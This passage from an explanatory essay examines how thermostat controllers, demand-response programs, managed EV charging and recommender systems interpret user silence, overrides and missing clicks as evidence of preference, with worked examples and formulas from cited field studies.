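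Interviews revealed some of the reasons. The slider on the wall had no numbers and moved the setpoint by only 1°F in either direction. One occupant said, "I never thought it ever did anything." Another was freezing and didn't know where the thermostat was. About three quarters of survey and interview participants knew that the slider changed the temperature, but only 36 percent knew about the button that turns the system on at night and on weekends. Most participants were students or staff in computer science, so people elsewhere may know less.

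The most frequently adjusted thermostats all had a wider range than the standard 1°F, averaging 7.3°F in either direction. Perhaps people adjust a thermostat more when it has a noticeable effect. Or the people who complain may be the ones who adjust thermostats, since the building's manager widened ranges in response to complaints. In either case, how often people change a zone's thermostat depends on more than how comfortable the zone is.

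The experiment in *Nudgeable, to a degree* varied the default temperature in student residence halls and how often the thermostats returned to it. Students tended to stay with the default in every version, mainly because changing it repeatedly took effort, they were concerned for other people's comfort, and they didn't know how the thermostats worked. Some didn't believe they could change it. A program that treated unchanged settings as a sign of comfort would have recorded students as satisfied when they were being considerate or were confused about the thermostat.

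People's habits also matter. In *A data driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response*, utilities adjusted air conditioners in 6,389 homes, and 12.9 percent of residents overrode the change. One of the main influences was how often a person normally changed the setpoint. A controller can account for this by comparing each home with its own past. The single-occupant homes in Kane and Sharma's study averaged 0.9 manual changes a day. If changes are independent, a resident with that habit would go a week without one only about once in 500 weeks, so a week without changes after a new setting is unusual and worth explaining. Someone who normally makes one change a month has a 79 percent chance of making none in a given week, whatever the controller does.

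If the active resident goes a week without adjusting the thermostat, she may like the new setting, or she may be on holiday. Her inactivity is still a change from her usual behaviour, whereas a week without adjustments is normal for the occasional user.

### Overrides with other causes

When someone does change the thermostat, a program has to work out what the change means. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, sent very short phone surveys to adults in 20 households in Colorado and Massachusetts, to ask about their actions before they could forget or revise their reasons. The system sent some surveys when someone changed the thermostat and others at random times when the person was home, and people could also fill one in whenever they liked. The questions covered whether they wanted to be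 warmer or cooler, how strongly, what they had done in the past hour that could affect the temperature, and why.

The researchers collected 528 surveys, and 220 of them gave a motive. In 118 of the 220, the person was reacting to feeling too hot or too cold. In 47 percent, the motive was at least partly something else, such as conditions outside, a daily routine, a practical task or another member of the household.

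These motives also cover windows, blinds, fans and other things that affect how warm people feel, so the share of thermostat overrides with another cause could be higher or lower than 47 percent. The households were volunteers, too. Still, given these answers, it is unsafe to assume that every override means the person who made it was uncomfortable.

Only one of the 220 answers mentioned money, but thrift could still explain cold homes. The survey asked people why they had taken an action, and thrift often keeps people from acting. Someone who leaves the heating at 17 °C all evening to save money has no action to explain.

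A model can allow for other motives by adding a background rate of overrides that doesn't depend on temperature. Suppose a resident turns the heating up because they are cold as often as the Average curve predicts, and for other reasons in 2 percent of hours. At 21 °C the curve also gives about 2 percent, so an override is about as likely to have another cause as to be due to cold. At 17 °C the curve gives 57 percent, so an override is almost certainly due to cold. A controller with this model would learn a lot from an override in a cold room and much less from one at an ordinary temperature, but Kaspar and colleagues found most overrides at ordinary temperatures.

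### Lowering the setpoint until somebody objects

If people rarely touch the thermostat, a controller can gather more evidence by changing the temperature and checking whether they react. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes a field study that did this in an occupied academic building in Ottawa. The company's founder co-authored the study, which appeared in the 15 March 2026 issue of *Energy and Buildings*.

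The controller makes a small temperature adjustment and waits to see whether occupants react. "If they are comfortable, nothing happens," the company says. If they are uncomfortable, they adjust the thermostat. The controller records a win when it lowers energy use without a reaction, and a loss when someone overrides it. It chooses its next setting with a method called a multi-armed bandit, named after the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The method returns more often to temperatures that have scored well but still tries the others from time to time.

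BrainBox AI reports that the controller saved up to 12.7 percent of energy in one zone, whose occupants were comfortable with slightly lower temperatures in winter. In another zone, people preferred warmer conditions and the controller kept it warmer. That difference supports the method, because a controller that ignored its occupants would have treated both zones alike. The difference is weaker evidence about the first zone, where the savings came from people not reacting.

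The scoring can go wrong when an occupant can't or won't react, because the method then picks whichever setting saves the most energy. Suppose that a day at 20 °C scores 10 points for energy saved and a day at 21 °C scores 5, but a day with an override scores −20 instead. One occupant overrides 20 °C on 30 percent of days and 21 °C on 5 percent. Her average scores are 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 for 20 °C and 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.75 for 21 °C, so the controller chooses 21 °C. Her colleague feels the cold just as much but never overrides, because he believes that the thermostat does nothing. His average scores are 10 and 5, so the controller chooses 20 °C for him.

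Comfy, an earlier office system, let occupants press "Warm" or "Cool" in a web app, then gradually relaxed the setting until somebody pressed a button again. Balaji and colleagues cite the company's own case study, which reported that 77 percent of users took part over six months and that energy use fell by 22 percent. Like the Ottawa controller, Comfy saved energy when occupants didn't respond. Comfy's signal about preferences was clearer, since pressing "Warm" is explicit feedback and takes one click. But its settings wore off, so a person who was always cold had to keep pressing the button. Such repeated effort was one of the main reasons students in the residence halls gave in to the default. The Ottawa controller records which temperatures people overrode, so one person's objections can in principle keep her comfortable for longer.

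Others make the same inference from silence less formally. Schneider Electric tested an AI controller in three of its own offices and one other building, and Facilities Dive reports that very few users switched it off, though they easily could have. A member of the Schneider team took this as a sign that "people are not noticing an issue". That is a fair description of what the company saw, but it doesn't mean there was no issue. Three of the four sites were also Schneider's own offices, where employees might be slower to turn off their company's product.

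### The edge of tolerance

The main problem with lowering the setpoint until somebody objects remains even if the occupant notices everything, knows how to use the thermostat and reacts reliably. Suppose a woman prefers 22 °C but touches the thermostat only when the room is more than 3 °C colder than that. Her controller starts at 22 °C and lowers the setpoint by 0.5 °C at a time. When she overrides it at 18.5 °C, it goes back up one step and stays at 19 °C, which is 3 °C colder than she prefers.

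The controller tries 21.5, 21, 20.5, 20, 19.5 and 19, and she does nothing, because even 19 is no more than 3 degrees too cold. At 18.5 she turns the heating up, so the controller goes back to 19 and stops. It has recorded six successes and one failure, but it has only found the lowest temperature she will tolerate. She spends the rest of the winter 3 degrees below the temperature she prefers.

A man who prefers 19.5 °C and reacts when the room is more than half a degree too cold would produce the same record. He would also override at 18.5, and his controller would also settle at 19, which suits him almost perfectly. What the controller learns is

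lower edge = preferred temperature − tolerance

This is one equation with two unknowns. Repeating the test would measure the edge more precisely without separating the two.

Testing warmer temperatures would add a second equation. If the woman also tolerates 3 degrees of extra warmth, a controller raising the temperature in steps would stop at 25, and the midpoint between 19 and 25 is 22. But if she tolerates only 1 degree of extra warmth, it would stop at 23, and the midpoint would be 21. The method works only if she tolerates heat and cold equally. A controller built to save energy would also be unlikely to heat the room to 25 °C in January.

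The temperature she chooses when she reacts may help more. If she turns the dial from 18.5 to 22, she has shown what temperature she wants, and a controller that goes back only to 19 discards that information. Google's older learning schedules avoid this mistake by using only temperatures that someone has set. Her first choice may still be wrong, since many people in Kane and Sharma's study changed their own setting again soon afterwards. A controller would do better to wait until she has stopped adjusting and use the last setting. She also needs a control that lets her choose the temperature she wants. The office slider moves only 1°F in each direction, so she couldn't have used it to ask for 22.

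People don't react at an exact threshold, so where the controller stops also depends on how fast it moves. Suppose residents follow the Average curve for mornings and evenings, and the controller starts at 22 °C and spends one hour at each half-degree step, with the room keeping up. It has a 53 percent chance of getting through the 18.5 step without anyone turning the heating up, so it will typically reach 18 before the first override and settle at 18.5. If it spends eight hours at each step, people have more chances to react on the way down, so the first override will typically come at 20 and the controller will settle at 20.5. The residents are the same in both cases, so the 2-degree difference comes from how long the controller spends at each step.

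Changing the temperature slowly has its own risk, because the calculation assumes that people judge a room by its temperature alone. If they judge it by what they are used to, as the people who rated a virtual dog's steps seemed to, they might never override a controller that lowered the temperature by half a degree a month. Some would have adapted and be content at 18 °C, but others would be wearing a coat indoors without having decided to, and both groups would count as successes.

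### What the studies compared overrides with

Telling whether a controller has reached a preferred temperature or only a tolerated one requires a measure of comfort other than overrides, and most of these studies didn't have one. Kane and Sharma acknowledge that they had no survey, and Kaspar and colleagues fitted their model to thermostat and weather records. BrainBox AI presents "No surveys" as an advantage of the Ottawa system, since people tire of answering them. That is an advantage in running a building, but without a separate measure of comfort, the 12.7 percent could have come from a zone where people prefer 19 °C or just put up with it.

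In a simulation, researchers can check a learned preference against the true one because they specified the true one. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tuned a controller to different types of simulated occupant and improved utility by up to 23 percent over a standard controller in a two-month test. This is good evidence that the algorithm can find a preference when the feedback contains one, but it doesn't show whether real occupants' feedback does.

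At the end of their study, Balaji and colleagues asked occupants to rate their comfort, and they gave the wall thermostats 2.9 out of 5 and the Genie app 4.2. Only 32 people answered, and they were looking back over many months. But the gap is large, and it would have been hard to infer from a log in which four zones out of five had fewer than five interactions a month. Balaji and colleagues also describe a university system called Thermovote, which asked occupants how they felt every ten minutes and adjusted the temperature to their answers. Over five months, the share of satisfied occupants rose from 25 to 100 percent, while energy use fell by 10 percent. So a building can sometimes save energy and make people more comfortable at once, though few people would put up with a question every ten minutes for long.

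Pathak and colleagues come closest to making the missing comparison in homes. Their random surveys included people who had left the thermostat alone and asked whether they wanted to be warmer or cooler, but the published analysis focuses on motives and actions and doesn't give the share who wanted a change. In a second phase with the same households, the researchers are adjusting the thermostats to imitate a utility's events and surveying people at the same time. This should show how many of the people who leave a changed thermostat alone would prefer the previous setting.

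## Learning how far household electricity use can be shifted

Before an evening of high demand, a grid operator needs to know the flexibility of a group of homes, meaning how much they can reduce their electricity use between five and eight o'clock, and for how long. Flexibility depends partly on what residents will tolerate, but the operator mostly sees how much electricity they use. The operator can therefore learn a home's flexibility fairly well while learning little about the residents' comfort.

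### An event from inside the home

*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a 17-month experiment with a large Canadian utility. In one group of 177 homes, the utility could control electric heating, water heaters and car chargers. During events lasting three hours in the morning or evening, it lowered the thermostat, switched off the water heater or delayed the car's charging. It messaged each household 21 hours before an event and again two hours before. Households could opt out in an app, either for all devices beforehand or for a single device during the event.

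Households normally earned 1 Canadian dollar for using 10 percent less electricity than usual, 2 dollars for 30 percent less and 3 dollars for 50 percent less. Suppose a family is on course to use 35 percent less, but turns the heating back up and ends at 15 percent. The override costs it a dollar. If a family leaves the heating down, the utility can't tell whether it is warm enough or is staying cold for the dollar.

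Some households get less notice than this. A service like Renew Home's aims to make its shifts imperceptible, so a family may not know during the evening that there was a shift to override.

### What the meter shows

During events, load in the homes that the utility controlled fell by 26 percent on average. Another group had the same equipment but had to switch devices off themselves in the app, and their load fell by only 5 percent. Load also fell by 5 percent in a group with no remote controls.

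As in the Sacramento pricing trial, the outcome depended on what happened when people did nothing. Different preferences are unlikely to explain the gap between the groups, because the researchers invited households to each group at random and similar shares accepted (42 and 48 percent).

People in the controlled homes opted out for only 4 percent of connected devices, and 90 percent of those opt-outs were for thermostats. People can feel a colder room, but a water tank that reheats after eight o'clock may make no difference to anyone. The average opt-out rate across all devices therefore probably makes people seem more accepting of the thermostat changes than they were.

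Load in these homes fell by 22 percent even on event days when nobody opened the app, and by 25 percent when somebody did. Some people will have read the message on their phone without opening the app, so the 22 percent figure includes households that knew about the event. Still, a utility can get most of its reduction from households that give no sign of paying attention. Bailey and colleagues found clear reductions in 80 percent of the controlled homes, which helps a utility plan for the next evening, but meter readings don't show whether the people in those homes were comfortable or had put on coats.

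### Longer events and the people who don't override

Overrides become more common as events get longer. Kane and Sharma cite a pilot by the utility National Grid in Worcester, Massachusetts, in which up to 30 percent of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, compared with 10 percent for a three-hour one. *A Novel Methodology for Longitudinal Studies of Home Thermal Comfort Perception* puts the figure at 20 percent for events longer than six hours and says studies offer little detail about why people override.

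Most of the increase in these figures could come from people having more time to react. If 10 percent override within three hours and the rate stays constant, about 25 percent (1 − 0.9^(8/3)) will override within eight. The figures therefore don't necessarily mean that people lose patience as an event goes on.

Households that don't override an event may not be content with it. Suppose a utility calls an eight-hour event in 100 homes and 30 override it. Of the other 70, 10 have a thermostat that is offline or an air conditioner that was already off, 20 are empty all day, and 15 have people home who don't notice the change. In the remaining 25, someone noticed and let it stand. The override rate is 30 percent of all homes but 55 percent of those where anyone noticed, and some of the 25 may have let the change stand because they wanted the payment.

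When the consultancy Guidehouse evaluated a National Grid thermostat program, it tracked opt-outs, connection problems and the share of air conditioners that were switched off or set to heat. A utility can use those records to identify homes that had nothing to override, but not people who failed to notice a change.

The override count also misses people who react early. Kane and Sharma mention residents who turn up the heating to prepare for a winter event. They also warn that thrifty households may already keep their homes barely comfortable. Utilities usually apply the same change to every participant, so these households may suffer most.

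Staying in a program is weak evidence of contentment too. National Grid (2017) reported that 98 percent of customers remained in the Worcester pilot after two years, but only close to 70 percent were satisfied. If those answers were representative, more than a quarter of customers stayed without being satisfied. The pilot enrolled people by default (National Grid, 2016), and most of them were on special prices without any devices the utility could control. Utility Dive reports that only about 1,000 of 11,000 participants chose the in-home technology. The 98 percent is therefore a poor measure of how people felt when the utility changed their thermostats.

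### When customers could not override

On a hot Tuesday in August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado could not adjust their smart thermostats for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. One customer found his locked at 78 or 79°F. Others wrote on social media that their homes had become as hot as 88°F.

An Xcel executive pointed out that the program was voluntary. Members got a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year, Boston 25 News (2022) reported. But this was the first time in the program's six years that customers couldn't override the thermostat settings, according to American Experiment's *Thousands of Xcel Energy customers locked out of their thermostats*. Joining a program that had always let people opt out of an event is poor evidence that they would accept an event they couldn't opt out of.

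Customers could not override the locked thermostats, so the absence of overrides doesn't strictly count as silence, though it would look like a perfect result in a log of successful overrides. Customers objected by complaining to a television station and by trying to turn the temperature down, which had no effect. A utility should record such failed attempts and leave locked events out of any estimate of what customers accept. The load data from a locked event is still useful, but only for estimating how far the buildings' electricity use can be shifted when the people in them have no say.

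### Measuring comfort during events in Alaska

Nambiar, Schiavon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Thermal Comfort and Participation in Residential Demand Flexibility Programs*, asked residents how they felt during demand flexibility events. They fitted heat pumps in three homes in Cordova, Alaska, and scheduled 60 events over one winter. Each event lowered the heating setpoint by 0.6 to 3.3 °C for one to three hours in the evening. In some events, the heat pump warmed the house for an hour first. *Enhancing Participation in Residential Demand Response*, the companion paper by Nambiar, Rosenberg and colleagues, reports that the researchers had shown residents how to override an event, so residents should rarely have stayed silent because they didn't know how to object.

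The researchers counted a "comfort action" when someone overrode the thermostat or turned on another source of heat. When they lowered the setpoint by 1.1 °C, people took no comfort actions in one-hour events, some in two-hour events and more in three-hour events. Lowering it by 3.3 °C instead made little visible difference in two-hour events but led to more comfort actions in three-hour events. Warming the house before a three-hour event led to fewer.

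Nambiar and colleagues conclude that comfort depended more on how long an event lasted than on how much the setpoint changed. The houses' slow cooling may explain much of this. In two-hour events without comfort actions, lowering the setpoint by 3.3 °C cooled the rooms by at most 1.1 °C, so residents never felt most of the change. In a draughty house, which cools faster, the size of the change could matter sooner.

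Some residents used wood stoves or space heaters during the three-hour events. The heat pump's load stayed low, so a utility that monitored only the heat pump would have recorded a success. The household's electricity meter would register a space heater but not a wood stove.

The researchers also texted residents surveys asking how warm they felt, whether they wanted a change and, if so, whether they would adjust the thermostat, wait or do nothing. In about two thirds of the answers, residents wanted no change. Residents who wanted to be warmer said so at a wide range of indoor temperatures, but they chose to adjust the thermostat only when the room was below about 18 °C. An override log would not have recorded the discomfort of those who chose to wait or do nothing.

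With only three homes and 30 survey answers, the study can show that such things happen, but not how often they happen elsewhere. One family's habits could produce much of the pattern by event length. The measure of comfort actions is also rough, because it relied on the indoor temperature rising during an event, and cooking dinner might also raise it. The study therefore doesn't establish that two hours is a safe limit for another utility's customers.

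### Charging a car by a deadline

Electric cars make part of the problem easier, because drivers usually care about having enough charge in the morning, not about when the car charges overnight. According to Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026), most managed charging programs charge the battery to a target level by the time the driver needs it and let the driver override a delay.

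Suppose a driver plugs in at 6 pm and asks for the car to be ready at 7 am. The car needs 28 kilowatt-hours and the charger supplies 7 kilowatts, so charging takes four of the thirteen hours. The software can schedule those four hours at any time in that period. If the driver might need the car unexpectedly, the software can charge the battery to a minimum level straight away and delay the rest.

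The departure time and target charge are explicit feedback, so the software doesn't have to keep guessing what the driver's silence means. It can also check whether it did what the driver asked. But the settings can go out of date, since someone who entered 7 am in January may leave at 9 am in July. The driver may also have just accepted a time that the app suggested. The software could meet the deadline every day without detecting either problem.

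Without such settings, a designer might infer the wrong preference from charging records. Gupta, Vreeland and colleagues (2025), in *The Untapped Potential of Smart Charging*, found that 72 percent of home charging of Rivian cars started when the driver plugged in, regardless of the electricity tariff. Owners had scheduled fewer than 26 percent of sessions. Cars start charging immediately by default, so these records are weak evidence that owners want them to. They estimate that rescheduling charging within the hours when cars were already plugged in would save owners an average of $140 a year.

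However, few drivers hand over control when invited to. *If you build it, they may not come* (Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson, 2026) tested managed charging among nearly all the known electric car owners served by one Californian electricity supplier, excluding homes with solar panels. Only 1.0 percent joined without a monthly payment, and 4.6 percent joined when offered $40 a month. Drivers could set a time for the car to be ready and could decline managed charging each time they plugged in.

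Burlig and colleagues take the low enrolment as a sign that people may strongly dislike sharing their data or giving up control. They may be right, but the offer came by email, and someone who never read it looks the same in the enrolment data as someone who refused. Even an offer to monitor charging without controlling it attracted only about 2 percent. Treating everyone who didn't join as opposed is as hard to justify as treating silence as approval.

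The choices of the people who did join were also hard to interpret. Only five formally left, but about 20 percent of those enrolled never used managed charging, in effect overriding it in every session. They still received any monthly payment they had been promised, and anyone measuring satisfaction by departures would have counted them as satisfied.

In Britain, the Intelligent Octopus Go tariff manages electric car charging around the battery level and departure time that drivers choose, according to Transport and Energy's *AI managed EV charging could save 650 on bills* (2025). In *AI in Charge*, Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues (2026) studied managed charging there in a large field experiment and found similar plug-in and override behaviour in the UK, the US, Germany and Spain. A company may therefore be able to use what it learns about drivers in one of these countries as a reasonable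 first guess about drivers in another.

An electric car's charging can be shifted only while the car is plugged in. Britain's grid operator, NESO, has tested paying drivers to plug in more often, while still meeting their charge levels and departure times.

### A procedure for estimating flexibility

To estimate how much a particular household can shift, a utility has to vary what it asks for. It could proceed as follows:

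1. Ask for firm limits, such as a lowest acceptable temperature or a departure time. IBPSA-USA's *How can we make Demand Response programs more attractive to residential customers?* suggests letting people choose how large a change they will accept.
2. Within those limits, choose the days, lengths and payments of events at random for each household, and keep overriding easy.
3. Record whether the equipment was working, whether anyone was home and whether they had seen the notice, along with overrides and any other heating or cooling they used.
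4. Estimate the change in load by comparing event hours with similar hours on other days, allowing for the weather.
5. Among events that people noticed, estimate how the chance of an override changes with length and payment.
6. After some of the events without an override, ask whether the household would have preferred no change.

For step 4, Bailey and colleagues fitted a separate equation to each household:

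log(load) = usual level for that time + β × event + effect of weather

Here "event" is 1 during an event and 0 otherwise. If β is −0.3, load falls to e^−0.3, or 74 percent, of its usual level. For step 5, a simple model is

log-odds of an override = a + b × hours − c × dollars lost by overriding

With invented values of 0.4 for b and 0.2 for c, one more hour raises the log-odds as much as two more dollars lower them, so the household would need about $2 more to be as likely to accept an extra hour. This price reflects what the household will tolerate for money, which may differ from what it would find comfortable. The payments also have to differ enough to affect people's choices. In the Canadian experiment, raising the top reward from $3 to $6 made no clear difference to load. If c is close to zero, the model can't give a sensible price.

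Overrides are so rare that a utility may never learn a household's preferences from that household's data alone. Participants in the Canadian experiment had about 50 events each over 17 months. A household that overrides one event in ten would override about five in that time, too few to separate the effects of event length and payment. The utility would have to use data from similar households, so its estimate for a family that never overrides would come mostly from other people's behaviour.

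## Learning from clicks, skips and items never seen

A ranker for a feed, shop or search engine faces much the same problem as a utility with a family that never overrides. One person's record contains too little information, so the ranker fills the gaps with data from people who have similar records. It has far more data than the utility, but nearly all of it concerns items that people didn't click, and the designer has to decide how to interpret the lack of a click.

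### How clicks become training data

The training data is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A click, a purchase or a finished programme puts a 1 in the cell, and every other cell holds a 0. The ranker learns a short list of numbers for each user and another for each item, and combines the two lists into a score. Training adjusts the numbers until cells with a 1 tend to score higher than cells with a 0. The ranker recommends the highest-scoring items that the user hasn't clicked yet.

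The 1s aren't enough, because a program that gave every cell the same high score would fit them perfectly. The ranker also needs examples of what people don't want, and these have to come from the 0s. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) described this problem in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, after building a television recommender. Someone who didn't watch a show may dislike it, not know about it or have been busy. The 1s are uncertain too, since a viewer may stay on the same channel out of inertia or fall asleep in front of the set.

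A user may have left an item unclicked because she didn't want it, didn't see it, or got everything she needed just by seeing it.

### Searches that end without a click

Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) pointed out in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that a search can succeed without a click. Someone who searches for the weather in New York, for example, can read the answer on the results page and leave. They called this good abandonment. Search engineers used to treat a search that ended without a click as a failure.

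To estimate how often people abandon a search because the results page has already answered it, the researchers sampled Google searches from the United States, Japan and China that users did not follow with a click or another search within 24 hours. They first judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each search. In the United States, it could have answered 54.8 percent of the abandoned phone searches and 31.8 percent of the abandoned computer searches. They then checked the pages Google had actually returned for the answerable searches. Averaged over the three countries, these pages clearly or possibly answered 70 percent of the phone searches and 56 percent of the computer searches.

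Li and colleagues couldn't ask the searchers, and they meant the first set of figures as upper limits. Even if the true shares were half as large, a ranker that counted every abandoned search as a failure would often penalise a page for answering well. In the log, a search for an exchange rate, which the results page answered, looks the same as a search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, which it didn't answer.

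One early response was to draw conclusions only from clicks, treating them as comparisons. If a search returns results A, B, C and D and the person clicks B and D, *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) infers that she would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. In a test on searches by 16 students, human assessors judged the inferred order better than the original for about 60 percent of searches and worse for about 10 percent. When nobody clicked, the order stayed as it was.

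Comparisons are also biased. A click on the second result can show that the person prefers it to the first, but a click on the first can't show a preference over the second, which the person may not have read. Programs trained on such comparisons therefore tend to reverse whatever order people saw.

### Counting a missing click as weak evidence

Hu and colleagues kept the 0s but gave them little weight. If r is the number of times someone watched a show, the weight of that cell is

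c = 1 + αr

They found that α = 40 worked well. A show that someone never watched gets a weight of 1, a show she watched once gets 41, and a show she watched twice gets 81. Training then looks for the user and item numbers that minimise

sum over all cells of c × (cell − score)² + a penalty on large numbers

where each cell is 1 or 0.

Suppose 100 viewers have such similar records that the model gives them all the same score for a show, and 10 of them have watched it once. If every cell counted equally, the best score would be 0.10. But the cells for the viewers who watched have a weight of 41, and the rest have a weight of 1, so the best score, ignoring the penalty, is (10 × 41) / (10 × 41 + 90 × 1), or 0.82.

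Researchers no longer propose this method, but later papers still compare against it. Its weakness is that it gives every 0 the same weight, so a show that someone has scrolled past fifty times counts as the same evidence of disinterest as one she has never heard of.

### Estimating whether someone saw the item

Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, addressed this by estimating exposure separately from preference. In their model, a person who hasn't seen an item can't click it, and a person who has seen it clicks according to her taste. Let μ be the chance that she saw the item, judged before looking at whether she clicked, and g the chance that she would click if she saw it. For simple yes-or-no clicks, Bayes' rule gives

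P(saw it | no click) = μ(1 − g) / (μ(1 − g) + 1 − μ)

Liang and colleagues use a bell curve in place of 1 − g, but the logic is the same. Suppose μ is 50 percent for a new song. If a devoted fan of the band, with g at 90 percent, didn't play the song, there is a 9 percent chance that she saw it. For someone with little interest and g at 10 percent, the chance is 47 percent. The program uses these figures as weights, so an unplayed song counts for much less in the fan's record. It then re-estimates everyone's tastes, recalculates the weights, and repeats.

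The starting value μ can depend on an item's popularity or on where people live. If a New Yorker hasn't visited a restaurant, that is better evidence about her taste when the restaurant is in New York than when it is in Las Vegas. The model matched or beat Hu and colleagues' method on records of music listening, scientific papers, bookmarks and visits to venues.

This reasoning is circular. If the fan has tired of the band and skips its new songs on purpose, the program will assume she never saw them and keep recommending the band. A log of what appeared on her screen would correct this, at least partly.

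### Weighting clicks by the chance that people looked

A log of what appeared on the screen doesn't record which items people read, and they read the top of a list more than the bottom. The propensity is the probability that a preference, if present, could show up in the data. For a ranked list, it is the probability that the user examines a given position.

Suppose a ranker shows item A near the top and item B further down, each 1,000 times.

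| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a user examines it | 80% | 20% |
| Clicks | 80 | 40 |
| Clicks per showing | 8% | 4% |
| Clicks per examination | 80/800 = 10% | 40/200 = 20% |

A received twice as many clicks as B, but among people who looked, B was twice as popular. An equivalent calculation divides each click by its propensity, so a click on A counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 clicks, and a click on B counts as 1/0.2, or 5. The resulting totals, 100 for A and 200 for B, estimate how many clicks each item would have received if everyone had looked.

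This works on average because the weight cancels the probability of examination. Suppose someone would click an item if she examined it, and she examines it with probability p. Her click appears in the data with probability p and counts as 1/p when it does, so her expected contribution is p × 1/p = 1, wherever the item was placed.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, made this into a way of training rankers. To judge a new ranking from old clicks, they calculate

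sum over clicked results of (position in the new ranking / propensity in the old one)

A lower total is better because it means the new ranking puts the results people clicked nearer the top. Results without a click don't enter the sum, so the designer doesn't have to interpret why people didn't click them. But the designer must know the propensities.

Joachims and colleagues estimated how likely people were to examine results at each position with a small experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For a week, the engine swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. Since the result didn't change, any fall in its clicks came from its position. If it got 100 clicks at the top and 30 from as many showings in fifth place, people were 30 percent as likely to examine fifth place. The lowest figure they used was about 12 percent. A ranker trained on three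 weeks of clicks, weighted using these estimates, then beat the engine's hand-tuned ranker in a live comparison.

### Noise and wrong propensities

Large weights make the estimates noisy. In the example, A's corrected rate is 10 percent, with a sampling error of about 2 points either way, and B's is 20 percent, with an error of about 6. If the ranker had shown each item only 100 times and got 8 clicks on A and 4 on B, one more click on A would raise its corrected rate by 1.25 points, but one more on B would raise B's by 5, so chance could easily reverse the order.

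Joachims and colleagues found this trade-off in simulations. A ranker that ignored position did better than one that corrected for it when there were few clicks. With more clicks, the uncorrected ranker hardly improved, while the corrected one approached the quality of a ranker trained on complete expert ratings.

A common compromise is clipping, which replaces any propensity below a threshold with the threshold. With a threshold of 25 percent, a click on B counts as 4 instead of 5, and B's estimated rate is 16 percent. That is too low, but the estimate varies less.

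The correction can also fail if the propensities are wrong. If 40 percent of users had examined B, its true rate would be 10 percent, the same as A's, and the corrected figures would wrongly favour B. If 20 percent examined it but the designer assumed 10, B's rate would come out at 40 percent, twice its true value. In the simulations, setting small propensities somewhat too high still gave better results than ignoring position, but setting them too low could do harm, so it is safer to guess high when unsure.

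Weighting clicks cannot correct for items that the ranker never shows, because those items have a propensity of zero and no clicks to weight. To learn whether people want them, the ranker has to show them to some users.

Changing the interface can also make the data less ambiguous. In *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) had 578 online workers choose a film to watch. They varied whether each poster came with a title, year, rating and genre, and whether people had to click or only hover to see more. They report that such design choices can improve the implicit feedback without making the interface worse to use. Someone who passes over a film after seeing its genre and rating presumably had better reasons than someone who saw only a poster.

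### What companies use now

Many companies now learn the effect of position and the appeal of the item together. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, describe the usual design, called an additive two-tower model, and cite versions for search at Airbnb and Yandex and for video recommendation at YouTube. One neural network scores the item's relevance and another scores its position, device and similar circumstances. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a probability:

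P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(position score + relevance score))

The company trains both networks on clicks, then discards the position network and ranks by relevance alone.

The two scores can be impossible to separate. Suppose item A always appears first and its scores add up to −2, while item B always appears second and its scores add up to −3. The items could be equally good, with second place lowering the total by 1; position could have no effect, with B worse by 1; or second place could lower the total by 3, with B better by 2. All three explanations predict the same clicks, so more data with the items in the same order won't distinguish them.

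Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity between what people want and how they err, but the ambiguity here has a practical solution. If the ranker sometimes swaps A and B, only one explanation will fit the clicks. Hager and colleagues prove that not every pair of positions has to share an item, as long as a chain of swaps links all the positions. Showing similar items in different positions can also work approximately.

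The analysis by Hager and colleagues helps explain an odd result from earlier studies, in which two-tower models did worse when they learned from clicks on a better ranker's results. A good ranker that always puts the same items on top provides few of the position swaps the model needs. They also show that if the model misdescribes how people click, and its errors are related to items' positions, the choices of the ranker that collected the clicks can make those errors worse.

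Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from simulations, which may overstate how well they work. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tested several on logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, where experts had rated the results of about 7,000 searches. Position clearly affected clicks, and the corrections reliably improved predictions of what people would click. But they didn't consistently improve the ranking as judged by the experts' ratings, and the choice of training objective and of the features describing each page made a larger difference. This may be because the corrections fail to isolate relevance or because the experts and the users wanted different things, and the logs aren't enough to tell which.

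### Choosing which unclicked items to learn from

Many recommenders train on pairs of items. For each item a user clicked, the program picks one she didn't click, called a negative, and adjusts its parameters so that the clicked item scores higher. Choosing negatives at random is simple, but some will be items she would have liked.

Chen, Lin and Xu (2026), in *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity*, choose items that are popular among people like her. Their program first trains with random negatives, then groups users by the numbers it has learned. It picks each unclicked item with a probability proportional to

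(clicks on the item within the user's group)^α

where α, between 0 and 1, keeps a few hits from dominating. The reasoning is that she has probably come across what her group likes, so not clicking it is a sign of disinterest.

That inference can fail because people also tend to like what their group likes. Let w be the chance that she wants an item and s the chance that she saw it, and suppose she clicks everything that she both sees and wants. Then

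P(wants it | no click) = w(1 − s) / (1 − ws)

The result is 9 percent for an obscure item with w and s both at 10 percent, and 17 percent for an item popular in her group, with w at 50 percent and s at 80 percent. The popular item is therefore the worse negative, although she very probably saw it. If its s were 95 percent, the result would fall to 5 percent. The method picks better negatives only if popularity is a very good guide to what people have seen.

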